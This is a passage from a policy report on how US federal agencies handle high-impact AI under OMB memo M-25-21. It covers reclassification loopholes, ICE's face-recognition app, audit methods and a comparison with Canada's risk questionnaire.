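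Even careful reviewers would miss some problems. An official who reads one file at a time may not notice that the software gives slightly lower scores to older applicants across thousands of jobs. Testing and monitoring could reveal that pattern, but they are among the precautions that reclassification removes. OPM encourages agencies to analyze completed hiring for signs of unfair outcomes, but M-25-21 does not require this of an agency that has reclassified its software.

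### Face recognition

Homeland Security's AI systems include a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. M-25-21 presumes that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact, so by April 3 the department should have taken the required precautions with the app, waived some of them, reclassified the app, certified it as a pilot or stopped using it. Because the department had not updated its inventory, the public could not check there which of these it had done by the deadline.

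In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, planned to give a face-recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. The app checks a person's immigration status. Some local police already had access to an ICE app (Anderson, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026).

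M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not city police. ICE would still be responsible for testing and monitoring an app it supplies, but it may have little control over how a local officer uses the result. Someone the app wrongly identified might also struggle to find out whether to complain to ICE or the police. Sharing an app can therefore weaken the protection in practice, even without a waiver or reclassification.

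### How to tell the explanations apart

Three agencies could each report no waivers for different reasons. Suppose each has 100 AI uses on the presumed list. The first takes the precautions with all 100. The second takes them with 60 and never documents what happened to the other 40. The third takes them with 30 and reclassifies the other 70.

OMB could distinguish agencies that complied from those that avoided the rules by requiring each agency to account for every presumed high-impact use, including those it reclassified, ran as pilots or stopped. Agencies that complied would also have test results and impact assessments. If an agency reclassified many systems in the weeks before April 3 without changing how they worked, it was probably trying to avoid the deadline. If two agencies use the same product in the same way and only one treats it as high-impact, at least one of them has probably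 made a mistake.

Auditors would then need to check whether the reclassifications were right. For a system that depends on human review, they could give officials some files without the AI's recommendation and see whether the officials reached the same conclusions as colleagues who had seen it. Auditors could check a random sample of systems rather than all of them. If an inspector general checked 50 reclassified systems at random and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below about 6 percent, since at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes only about one time in 20.

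OMB leaves most of these judgments to the agencies for practical reasons. The government reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and Friedler and Selbst argue that a single technical office could not supervise them all. Agencies also have expertise that OMB lacks, such as a health department's ability to judge medical software. The drawback is that compliance mostly depends on whether an agency has followed the right steps, which OMB can check, rather than on whether the AI produces good results.

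Canada instead requires agencies to classify every system using a standard questionnaire, which produces a risk score. A higher score brings stricter duties and requires more senior approval. For the riskiest systems, that approval must come from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. Officials can still slant their answers or lower the score by promising safeguards, but the agency must publish the completed questionnaire.
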